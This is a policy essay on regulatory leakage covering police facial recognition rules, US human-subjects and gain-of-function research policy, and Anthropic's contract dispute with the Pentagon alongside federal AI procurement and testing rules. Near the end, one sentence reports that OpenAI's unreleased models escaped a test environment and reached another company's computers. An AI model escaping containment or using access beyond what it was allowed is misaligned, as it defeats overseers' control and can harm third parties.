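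In July 2026, San Francisco's supervisors were due to consider a large bill that would further reduce oversight of surveillance technology, according to *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026). By November, *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) described the city's change in policy as a reversal.

Austin added rules in April 2026, when the council voted 10–0 for an ordinance on surveillance technology, according to the council tracker Y'ALL, City Hall (2026). A February draft of the council's instructions, Austin City Council's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), called for council approval before a department agreed to share surveillance technology "or the information it provides" with an outside body. That would cover a standing arrangement with Leander, though a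 detective's one-off email might not count as an agreement. The draft also prohibited facial recognition "inconsistent with City policy", leaving the details to the 2020 resolution. Bradshaw, in *What To Know About Austin's TRUST Act*, reports that the adopted version does not allow facial recognition tools.

The ordinance grew out of opposition to a plan for cameras in city parks. The council still narrowly approved a contract for mobile park cameras on December 3, 2026, to deter car break-ins (Shen, 2026, *Austin City Council approves mobile park security camera contract*).

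### Police access and civil liberties

Supporters of police access argue that the software finds suspects and missing people faster and more cheaply. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made this case against San Francisco's ban in Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that the private network in New Orleans helped with two emergencies in 2025, the New Year's attack that killed 14 people and the escape of ten prisoners from the city jail. Sena's argument is harder for a city to answer than the general claim about efficiency, because once another agency has a possible name for a murderer, a rule that forbids detectives to look at it may seem perverse.

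Civil liberties groups object to facial recognition's errors and to the surveillance it could allow even if it were accurate. By May 2024 at least seven Americans had sued over wrongful arrests involving facial recognition, and six of them were Black. A 2019 federal study found the tools less accurate for people of colour. Accurate live recognition would let the government record who attends a protest or visits a clinic. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* warned that face surveillance would discourage civic life and entangle people with immigration enforcement.

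The emergencies in New Orleans support an exception like Austin's, which allows facial recognition when danger is imminent, with approval and a public report. They are a weaker justification for secret searches for robbery suspects or for a watchlist that a private citizen compiles.

### Ways to close the gap

Both cities in the Post investigation had already forbidden officers to receive facial recognition results. Austin's rule was strictly worded, but its officers still emailed police in Leander for help with searches. Such a rule needs a penalty that someone will actually impose. It also has to address unsolicited results, since an exception for them gives officers a reason to hint that they want a search rather than request one.

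A statewide law would also bind neighbouring cities. Texas, unlike Austin, could stop Leander from running the searches. By 2024, the Security Industry Association, a trade group, had counted 22 jurisdictions with bans, and Vermont was the only state among them. A state law could not bind federal agencies, and it would cover a network like Project NOLA only if it also applied to private operators.

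Audit logs help to detect misuse. In two separate quarters, more than 20% of searches in Austin's licence-plate reader logs had neither a case number nor a clear reason, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Emails reveal improper use by APD of license plate reader program*. The Daily Texan's *Austin to end license plate data collection program following audit, community pushback* (2025) reports that the city ended the programme in June 2025 after an audit found that its data could reach outside agencies, including immigration enforcement. But when Leander runs a search on Austin's behalf, the record is in Leander's account, so auditors would need access to both cities' records. San Francisco adopted new safeguards for plate data in October 2026 after similar laws had failed to prevent questionable searches, according to *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's 'Performative'* (Sturm,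 2026).

Courts could also exclude evidence that police found through a banned search, which would remove much of the reason to run one. This would be difficult now because police use the match only as a lead, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it. A disclosure requirement would have to come first. Exclusion would not help someone whom police wrongly arrest and release before trial.

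Canada's privacy commissioner instead held the police responsible for using data that their supplier had collected illegally. In February 2021 the commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that Clearview, an American company, had broken Canadian privacy law by collecting people's images without consent. Clearview disputed that the law applied to it. In June the commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, had broken the separate law for federal agencies by using Clearview's database. He reasoned that a government body may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it illegally. The RCMP had at first told him, wrongly, that it did not use Clearview, and it later could not account for most of its searches.

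The RCMP rejected the commissioner's finding but agreed to carry out his recommendations. It argued that the law did not expressly require it to check whether a private supplier had acted legally, and that such a duty would be unreasonable. Police can ask how a company obtained billions of photographs, even though they buy too many services to audit every supplier. The EU's AI Act puts a comparable burden on police who borrow an intelligence service's tool. The commissioner asked Parliament to write the duty into law.

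This remedy works even when the supplier is abroad, because the rule already binds the domestic agency that is buying. But it applies only if the supplier broke a law. If Project NOLA's scanning is legal for a private group, the Canadian principle would not stop New Orleans police from using the results. The city would need a broader rule that bars its police from accepting information from others that they may not collect themselves.

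## US research rules that follow federal money

US rules on research with human subjects apply mainly as conditions on federal money, as do newer policies on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. A university that accepts a federal grant agrees to follow the rules, but a company that pays for its own experiments may not have to.

### From one department to fifteen

The human-subjects rules began in the health department, which paid for most of this research. In 1966 the Surgeon General ordered institutions that received Public Health Service money to review the ethics of their human research. The department turned this policy into regulations in 1974, while Congress was investigating abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which the Service had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The regulations covered all human research that the department conducted or supported,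 but no other research.

The department later proposed to cover every human study at the institutions it funded, no matter who paid for it. In September 1980 a presidential commission on medical ethics told the department that it lacked the legal authority to do this, and the White House budget and science offices agreed. The department dropped the proposal from its final rules in January 1981.

The commission's December 1981 report, reprinted in the Federal Register's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1982), surveys 23 federal bodies that conducted or supported human research. Of the 22 outside the health department, 17 had rules much like the department's. Four had no formal rules, including three transport agencies whose parent department had been drafting some since at least 1977. Some agencies' rules covered only part of their research. NASA required an ethics review for experiments by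 its own staff but not for those it paid others to do. The Department of Education required one for contracts but not for grants, so an official could have avoided a review by changing the type of award.

The commission recommended that the president require every agency to adopt the health department's regulations as a "common core". It wanted to protect subjects better, reduce the burden on universities, remove more than 200 pages of duplicate rules and simplify oversight. Its stated aims did not include stopping researchers from seeking out a lenient funder.

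Adoption took almost ten years, although the agencies agreed on the substance fairly quickly. An interagency committee began work in May 1982, and by March 1985 every affected agency had accepted a model text. Turning it into binding regulations took six more years. The White House science office asked for public comments in 1986 and received more than 200. The agencies proposed a rule in 1988 and heard from another 66 commenters, mostly about administrative matters such as who should report scientific misconduct. All the agencies had to accept each revision because each agency would issue the text under its own legal authority. Fifteen departments and agencies published it together in the Federal Register on June 18, 1991, as the *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991). By 2001 the number had reached 18, according to the National Academies.

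### How the duty reaches a researcher

The shared text is known as the Common Rule. Each agency has an identical copy in its own part of the federal regulations and applies it to the research it conducts or funds. This is the joint policymaking that Freeman and Rossi describe, though it involves far more agencies than their car emissions example.

An institution that wants federal money for human research first gives the government a written assurance that it will follow the rule. The assurance names an institutional review board, a committee of at least five people that must include someone from outside the institution and someone whose main concerns are not scientific. Before a study can receive money, the board must find that its risks are reasonable, that it selects subjects fairly and that it will obtain informed consent where the rule requires it. The institution certifies the approval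 to the funding agency, and the board reviews the study again at least once a year, although the current rule exempts some low-risk studies from this yearly review. The researcher therefore answers mainly to the institution's board, and the institution has reason to be careful because it could lose its grants.

One office in the health department leads the system. In 1991, a university with a broad assurance on file there could use that assurance for work funded by other agencies instead of negotiating with each one. Universities could also promise to apply the rules to all their human research, including privately funded studies. Many did, so the rules covered some research that the government could not have regulated directly.

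Enforcement was weak at first. The commission found that until 1981, seven years after the regulations appeared, the health department had never punished an investigator for misconduct in human research it funded.

### The order that binds the CIA

President Reagan signed *Executive Order 12333*, the main order on US intelligence activities, in 1981. Section 2.10 forbids intelligence agencies to sponsor, contract for or conduct research on human subjects except under the health department's guidelines, and requires them to document consent as those guidelines provide. Because the rule covers contracted research, an agency cannot avoid it by hiring a laboratory. President Carter had issued a similar provision in 1978, after Congress exposed the CIA's drug experiments on people who did not know they were subjects.

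The CIA therefore never had to sign the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as following the rule because of the order. Neither agency has a copy of the rule in its own regulations.

Like the 2024 AI framework for national security, section 2.10 extends a civilian standard to intelligence agencies on presidential authority alone. Trump ended the framework after less than two years, but section 2.10 has lasted for 45 years. One reason may be that it places little burden on the agencies. In 1980 the CIA told the commission that it had fewer than ten human-subject research projects of its own and fewer than ten outside grants or contracts, with under 100 subjects in all.

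The order still leaves room for dispute about what counts as research, because the head of each agency makes the final judgment on which of its activities the rule covers. The advocacy group Physicians for Human Rights argued in *Experiments in Torture* (2010) that CIA medical staff had conducted illegal research by recording how prisoners reacted to interrogation techniques and using the results to refine the techniques. The CIA denied doing any research on prisoners.

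### The revision of 2011 to 2018

Revising the shared text took almost as long as adopting it. HHS first asked for ideas in July 2011, and the agencies published a formal proposal in 2015 and a final rule in January 2017. The Trump administration then delayed the rule. It took effect in July 2018, and most duties started in January 2019.

The proposal needed agreement from many agencies, and it would also have made major changes. It would have required consent for research on leftover blood and tissue even after researchers had removed the donors' names. Many scientists objected, and the agencies dropped the idea after receiving more than 2,000 comments on the proposal. They also dropped a plan to cover most clinical trials at institutions that receive federal money for human research, regardless of who funded the trial. That plan would have closed part of the gap that the department had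 failed to close in 1981.

The revision added the Department of Labor and AmeriCorps, the national service agency. HHS now lists 21 bodies that follow some version of the rule. But when HHS last reviewed the list in January 2026, the Justice Department, one of the original fifteen, had said only that it intended to adopt the new version. Agencies that start with the same rule can end up with different versions if one is slow to update its copy.

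The rule still does not cover research that no participating agency conducts or funds, as the National Academies' *The Regulatory Framework for Protecting Humans in Research* explains. Drug and device companies mostly have to follow similar FDA rules, even for research they fund themselves, because they need the agency's approval to sell their products. An internet company that experiments on its users usually does not have to follow such rules.

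### Facebook's emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another, then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. The largest effect was tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations, but the researchers noted that across all of Facebook it could amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

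Nobody asked the users for specific consent, and the paper relied instead on their acceptance of Facebook's general data policy. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two authors had worked on the study at Cornell University. Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to review the experiment, because Facebook had run it independently and Hancock, a Cornell professor, had seen only results and no data on identifiable people. Yet the paper credited all three authors with designing the research. Cornell researchers could thus help design an experiment and publish its results without university review, as long as the company handled the users and their data.

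Whether the rules applied also depended on who funded the study. Cornell's announcement at first named the Army Research Office as a funder, but the university later corrected it to say that the study had no outside funding. If the Army had paid, the Pentagon's copy of the Common Rule would have applied to the same experiment.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the study, printed an editorial expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. The journal accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule. Journals can make ethics review a condition of publication, but this does not constrain a company that does not publish its results.

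Extending the rule to companies would not necessarily have stopped the experiment. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, argued at the time that a review board could properly have approved it without full consent because the risk was so small. A broad extension might also require review boards for routine product tests, which companies run constantly. But the risk to a subject does not depend on who pays for the research, and since 2002 Maryland has required human research in the state to follow the federal rules regardless of funding. James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued in 2014 that Facebook's experiment had broken this law.

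### Did human research move?

Facebook's experiment is a case of persistence, because the company already tested changes on its users and nothing suggests that the Cornell researchers moved a planned university study to Facebook to escape review.

One case in the commission's report comes closer to migration. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tried an early gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy while his request to do similar work at UCLA was still pending. He did not tell the patients or the review committees abroad that he was using recombinant DNA. But Cline still depended on American grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, required special review of his new applications. Its advisers voted to end two of his grants and let another scientist take over a third.

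Cline's case shows that funding conditions can constrain a researcher even abroad, at least if the researcher wants more federal money, but it does not show how common such moves were. Calculating a leakage rate would require counts of human studies by source of funding before and after 1974, and the commission could not even find out how many people took part in federally funded research. The health department had figures only for some of its in-house programmes.

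### US policies on dangerous pathogen research

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, but a small part could make a pathogen more dangerous. Supporters say this work helps scientists prepare for outbreaks, while critics fear an accident could start one.

The White House paused new federal funding for some studies of influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014. The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS introduced a panel to review risky projects it was considering funding. But the funding agency, usually NIH, decided which projects to send to the panel. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and approved almost all of them without changes.

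In 2024 the Biden administration issued a single policy for all federal funders, to start on May 6, 2025. On May 5, Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

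The new policy bans federal funding for research it defines as dangerous gain-of-function. Borderline proposals go to one review body for the whole government, so an agency no longer has the only say over its own grants. But the funding agencies set up this body, and it only makes recommendations. Reason notes that public oversight fully independent of the funders would require an act of Congress.

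The review body was due by October 18, 2026, and guidance for research institutions by November 17. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspension that Trump ordered in 2025 continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. It halted 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter oversight, as saying the policy could turn out too lax or too strict in practice.

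### What happens when private money pays

All of these policies depend on federal funding. In 2014 the White House could only ask privately funded researchers to pause voluntarily. The 2017 review covered projects HHS was considering funding, and the 2024 policy also relied on conditions attached to federal money. The 2025 order directed officials to develop a strategy for research without federal funding and to propose legislation where they lacked authority. The 2026 policy leaves that task to a working group and acknowledges in a footnote that only a statute can stop all such research by American organisations.

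| Who does the research and who pays | What the 2026 policy does |
|---|---|
| A university, with federal money | Bans funding for dangerous research; requires outside review of borderline projects |
| The same university, with private money | Requires it to identify such research and report it every year; encourages it to prevent and stop dangerous research |
| A company or laboratory with no federal money | Encourages equivalent oversight; refusal may count against it if it later seeks federal money |
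| Anyone in a "country of concern", with federal money | Bans the funding |
| A laboratory in another country, with federal money | Requires the funding agency to check that local oversight is adequate |

Separate federal rules apply to anyone who possesses certain listed pathogens, including privately funded laboratories, but they cover only what is on the list. The 2026 policy also excludes purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern.

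A related policy uses the government's buying power to reach private suppliers. From October 2027, when it takes full effect, researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen both orders and customers. A supplier that screens federal grantees' orders may decide to screen everyone's, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that nothing requires this. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to take on the cost. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would provide a basis for covering all suppliers. Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market, since they would otherwise have to compete with firms that skip the checks.

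### Foreign partners

A subaward is a share of a grant that the recipient passes on to another institution. The grant's conditions apply to that institution too, but the agency deals mainly with the first recipient and may have little contact with the laboratory that does the work.

In the best-known case, EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, passed roughly $600,000 of NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The HHS inspector general found in 2023 that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. The Wuhan institute did not hand over laboratory records that NIH asked for, and NIH had no direct grant to the institute that it could use to press for them.

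This was a serious failure of oversight, but it is poor evidence that the 2014 pause drove research to China. The EcoHealth grant began in June 2014, four months before the pause, and the partnership predated the grant.

NIH stopped making new foreign subawards in May 2025 while it designed a system that funds foreign partners through separate, linked grants, so that it can track their money and deal with them directly. The 2026 policy adds the ban on countries of concern and the check on local oversight. Neither change affects research that foreign governments fund on their own.

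### Has pathogen research moved?

There is no documented case of a scientist switching to private or foreign money because of these policies, but a 2022 dispute at Boston University shows how easily it could happen. Officials at NIH's infectious disease institute complained that they had learned about a coronavirus experiment from the researchers' paper. The university replied that it did not have to tell them in advance, partly because it had paid for the experiment itself, although federal grants had helped to develop the tools. There is no sign that it used its own money to avoid a review.

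The 40 suspended projects are a good test case for measuring leakage. If ten of them had continued with other money because of the suspension, the leakage rate by number of projects would be one quarter. To establish that the suspension was the reason, a researcher would have to ask the scientists what they had planned before it.

The annual reports on privately funded work could eventually provide better data, but they begin after the ban and so include no earlier data for comparison. They also leave out laboratories that receive no federal money, which have the greatest incentive to take in displaced work. The policy lets institutions treat the details as confidential business information, so outsiders may never see them.

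### Why one text lasted and the other did not

Both efforts took about ten years to produce a government-wide policy, from 1981 to 1991 for human subjects and from 2014 to 2024 for pathogens. The Common Rule then went 26 years without a major revision, while Trump ordered the pathogen policy replaced a day before it was due to take effect.

The Common Rule was easier to adopt. Most agencies already followed the health department's model, so the rule required little change from them, and universities would benefit from a single set of rules. Agencies could add their own provisions, and each kept the final say on which of its activities the rule covered. The rule also bans very little outright. It sets out how researchers can get approval, and most reasonable studies can get it.

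The pathogen policies can stop a project altogether, so a dispute over a definition is also a dispute over whether someone's work can continue. NIH had to judge projects that it also wanted to fund. Scientists still disagree about which experiments are too dangerous, and suspicion that research caused the COVID-19 pandemic has made the subject far more partisan. Agencies could agree on how a review board should work without settling any comparable question.

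The legal form of the two policies also affects how long they last. The agencies can change the Common Rule only by proposing new regulations, taking public comments and publishing a final text. The pathogen policies are executive documents that a president can replace much faster. The 2026 version gives the White House final approval of every agency's implementation plan, which should keep the agencies consistent for as long as the White House supports the policy.

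## AI developers that accept limits and competitors that do not

The government can set conditions for researchers who take its grants, and AI companies can set conditions when they sell to the government. A company's conditions cover only its own models, so a buyer who objects can go to a competitor. Governments have a similar problem with voluntary safety testing, because a developer that declines can still release its model.

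### Two limits in Anthropic's Pentagon contracts

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It is also undisputed that the company's policy for military users was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

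These limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, extending the demand to all suppliers.

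| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
| February 26 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
| February 27 | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces that the company is a "supply chain risk"; OpenAI announces its own Pentagon agreement |
| March 3–4 | Hegseth signs the formal designation and notifies Anthropic |
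| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and Washington, D.C. |
| March 26 | The California court temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| April 8 | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the designation |
| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

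Hegseth's announcement went much further than the formal designation, which excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, the same category that OMB's civilian AI rules leave out. The announcement barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, so a company that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude to run its website. Anthropic also lost customers that had no part in the dispute because of Trump's order. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the government's personnel office stopped using Claude within a week.

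### Who decides what the military may do with AI

The government argues that law sets the limits on military action and that a supplier should not add its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, also objected on practical grounds. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit, which a commander could hardly depend on during an attack.

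Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, American agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. An agency could use a model to combine such records with other data and track millions of people, and each purchase might still be lawful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

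Anthropic's reliability argument is easier to accept from a supplier than its surveillance argument, because a supplier knows how its product fails, though the reliability argument will weaken as models improve. The surveillance argument is about what the law should permit, and the government can fairly reply that Congress should decide that. But a company that declines to sell for one purpose does not prevent the government from pursuing that purpose. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

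### Two courts, two results

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin reviewed the designation under a 2010 procurement law, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but Lin found that Anthropic had no way to do this. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic.

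The government's own conduct undermined its case. At the February meeting, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and broken the procurement law. She cancelled the designation, the ban on contractors' dealings with the company and other agencies' steps to carry out Trump's order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

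The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged that decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. The majority there gave the Pentagon much more latitude. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

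For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, while Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the wider bans. Neither result is final. By November 20, the Washington court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October.

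Congress may settle part of the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill would bar the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

### Did the restricted uses move?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its Pentagon agreement kept much the same limits as Anthropic's. The companies' own words allow a comparison.

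| | Surveillance | Weapons | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's military usage policy | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic offered to drop most other restrictions |
| Altman, February 27 | "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance" | "human responsibility for the use of force" | None mentioned |
| OpenAI's later statement | No mass domestic surveillance | No directing of autonomous weapons | No high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores |

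Altman's wording on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's, because a human can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets. The wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* is closer to a ban. OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI's limits may add nothing to existing law. Altman wrote that the Pentagon already "reflects them in law and policy" (quoted in The Intercept, 2026). If the limits only repeat current rules, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for any lawful surveillance, including the kinds that worried Anthropic. It could also loosen the weapons limit by rewriting its own policy, and NSPM-11 has since ordered an update to the directive on autonomous weapons. The Intercept objected that OpenAI had offered no proof of its claims. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon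 red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

According to OpenAI, the contract moved to it without the restricted uses. According to its critics, the Pentagon is now allowed to use OpenAI's models for some of what Anthropic had forbidden. Neither account shows that it has done so. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out both uses, so if the Pentagon kept to them, Claude was doing no such work that could pass to a competitor. Calculating a leakage rate requires a fall in the restricted activity among bound actors, and here there was probably no such activity to begin with. Anthropic mostly lost work that its own rules allowed.

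The Pentagon later made deals with eight firms. If officials followed Hegseth's January memorandum, all eight contracts permit any lawful use. A firm might still publish principles against surveillance or autonomous weapons, or train its model to refuse certain tasks, but its principles would not bind the Pentagon unless the contract included them.

OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If all the leading developers insisted on the same enforceable limits, the Pentagon would have to accept them, build its own models or use open-weight ones. Hegseth's memorandum discourages developers from insisting, because those that want limits stricter than the law have to give up Pentagon work to competitors that don't. Researchers have measured such gains for companies not bound by foreign bribery rules, but the evidence from military AI comes mainly from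 this one dispute.

### The termination clause in NSPM-11

In June 2026 Trump's memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, made the government's position in the dispute a general policy. Section 3(b) requires the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to end contracts with AI companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies even to companies that are only subcontractors.

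An agency can terminate a contract for default, when the contractor has broken its obligations, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants the contract. A contractor that defaults may have to compensate the government. An agency can use termination for convenience to drop a supplier that has done nothing wrong, but it normally pays for work already done.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes the targets as companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says observers largely see the clause as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

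The memorandum's text is less definite. Its most relevant policy is that no company may have "the capability to prevent use of" an AI system on which American forces depend, or to disable or materially change it without the government's approval. A remote off switch would plainly break that policy. A contractual ban that the company cannot technically enforce may not break it, although an agency could argue that a right to sue over a banned use is also a way to prevent it. It is also unclear how many refusals make a repeated pattern. A company that refused only to help with illegal surveillance should be safe, because the memorandum also forbids such surveillance.

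Agency heads may make exceptions for up to a year at a time, for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense points out that this leaves room for the National Security Agency (NSA) to keep using Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model. An agency with a strong enough need for a model can therefore keep a supplier whose limits the government officially rejects.

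Most developers have no such leverage. For them, the clause makes a limit much more expensive to keep, because they could lose work across the national security agencies over a dispute with one agency. The clause also gives their competitors a good reason not to adopt the limit.

### The civilian purchasing clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, issued its own contract terms for AI at the end of September, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The terms are a temporary change to the agency's purchasing rules, ahead of a formal regulation. They became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and officials may add them to existing ones.

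The clause covers AI that the government buys, including document and office software with AI features. It generally leaves out tools that a contractor uses internally. A contractor that supplies a language model must:

- make reasonable efforts to have it answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty;
- tell the government within seven days about material changes that increase bias, weaken safeguards or make its answers worse; and
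- let the government test it for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

The government can stop using the model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that officials could use the vague phrase about ideology to reject suppliers whose content they dislike (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology partly shared her concern but thought the final version was much less open to political abuse than earlier drafts.

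Whether the clause covers a buyer depends on who awards the contract. GSA's purchasing rules govern its own contracts, including the large ones that other agencies can order from. An agency that buys a model through GSA will normally get the clause, but one that awards a separate contract under its own rules may not. Two departments could therefore buy the same model on different terms.

Subcontractors must follow the clause only if they handle government data. Suppose a company sells an agency a fraud-detection tool that combines another developer's model with a third firm's cloud service. The clause applies to the cloud firm because it stores the agency's records. It doesn't apply directly to the model's developer if that developer only licenses its software and never sees the records. The main contractor stays responsible and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but it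 may have little power to change a model that another company trained.

An external affairs executive at the chipmaker Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for privacy but works less well for accuracy and safeguards, which depend mainly on the developer.

The clause also treats open models unequally. Main contractors need not pass on its foreign-control requirements for models whose developers publish the weights, code and training data, but this exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

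### Voluntary testing before release

The purchasing clause affects developers that want government business. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order meant to cover the most capable new models, whoever buys them, but participation is voluntary. Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days of classified testing, mainly of its ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, before they release it to other trusted partners. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the NSA decides which models are advanced enough to qualify.

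A developer can apparently release a model even if the testers still have concerns, but the government has other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center took this as a sign that the administration might act before its own testing had finished. Taking part in voluntary testing gives a company no clear protection from these powers, which also apply to companies that stay out.

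In early August the White House presented a more detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents, based on accounts from people familiar with the process. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though one source said it defines neither phrase clearly. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready for release, and their own staff would have limited access during the review.

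Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exemption in the Washington Examiner article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026). A closed developer controls its model, the safeguards around it and customers' access, so testers can examine the product people will use. After an open-weight release, users can retrain the model, attach tools to it and create thousands of variants. A test of the original might be obsolete within days and still lead users to think the government had approved the model.

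Oktenli also argued that a review would favour large companies, slow American developers and help China. Open weights let independent researchers study a model and let hospitals or power companies run it without sending data to a supplier. Military users can adapt such a model without depending on a supplier's policies, an advantage the Anthropic dispute illustrates. Oktenli would focus testing on finished systems with access to passwords, networks and other tools. Closed models were behind the recent security incidents he cited, including one in which OpenAI's unreleased models escaped a test environment and reached another company's computers.

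There is a strong reason to test open-weight models before release, even though users can later make them more dangerous and a reassuring result may become obsolete. If a test finds a model dangerous, that finding still holds after others modify it, because anyone can still download the original. Testing before release also matters more for open models because nobody can recall the copies, whereas the developer of a closed model can restrict access or add safeguards if testers find a serious problem after launch.

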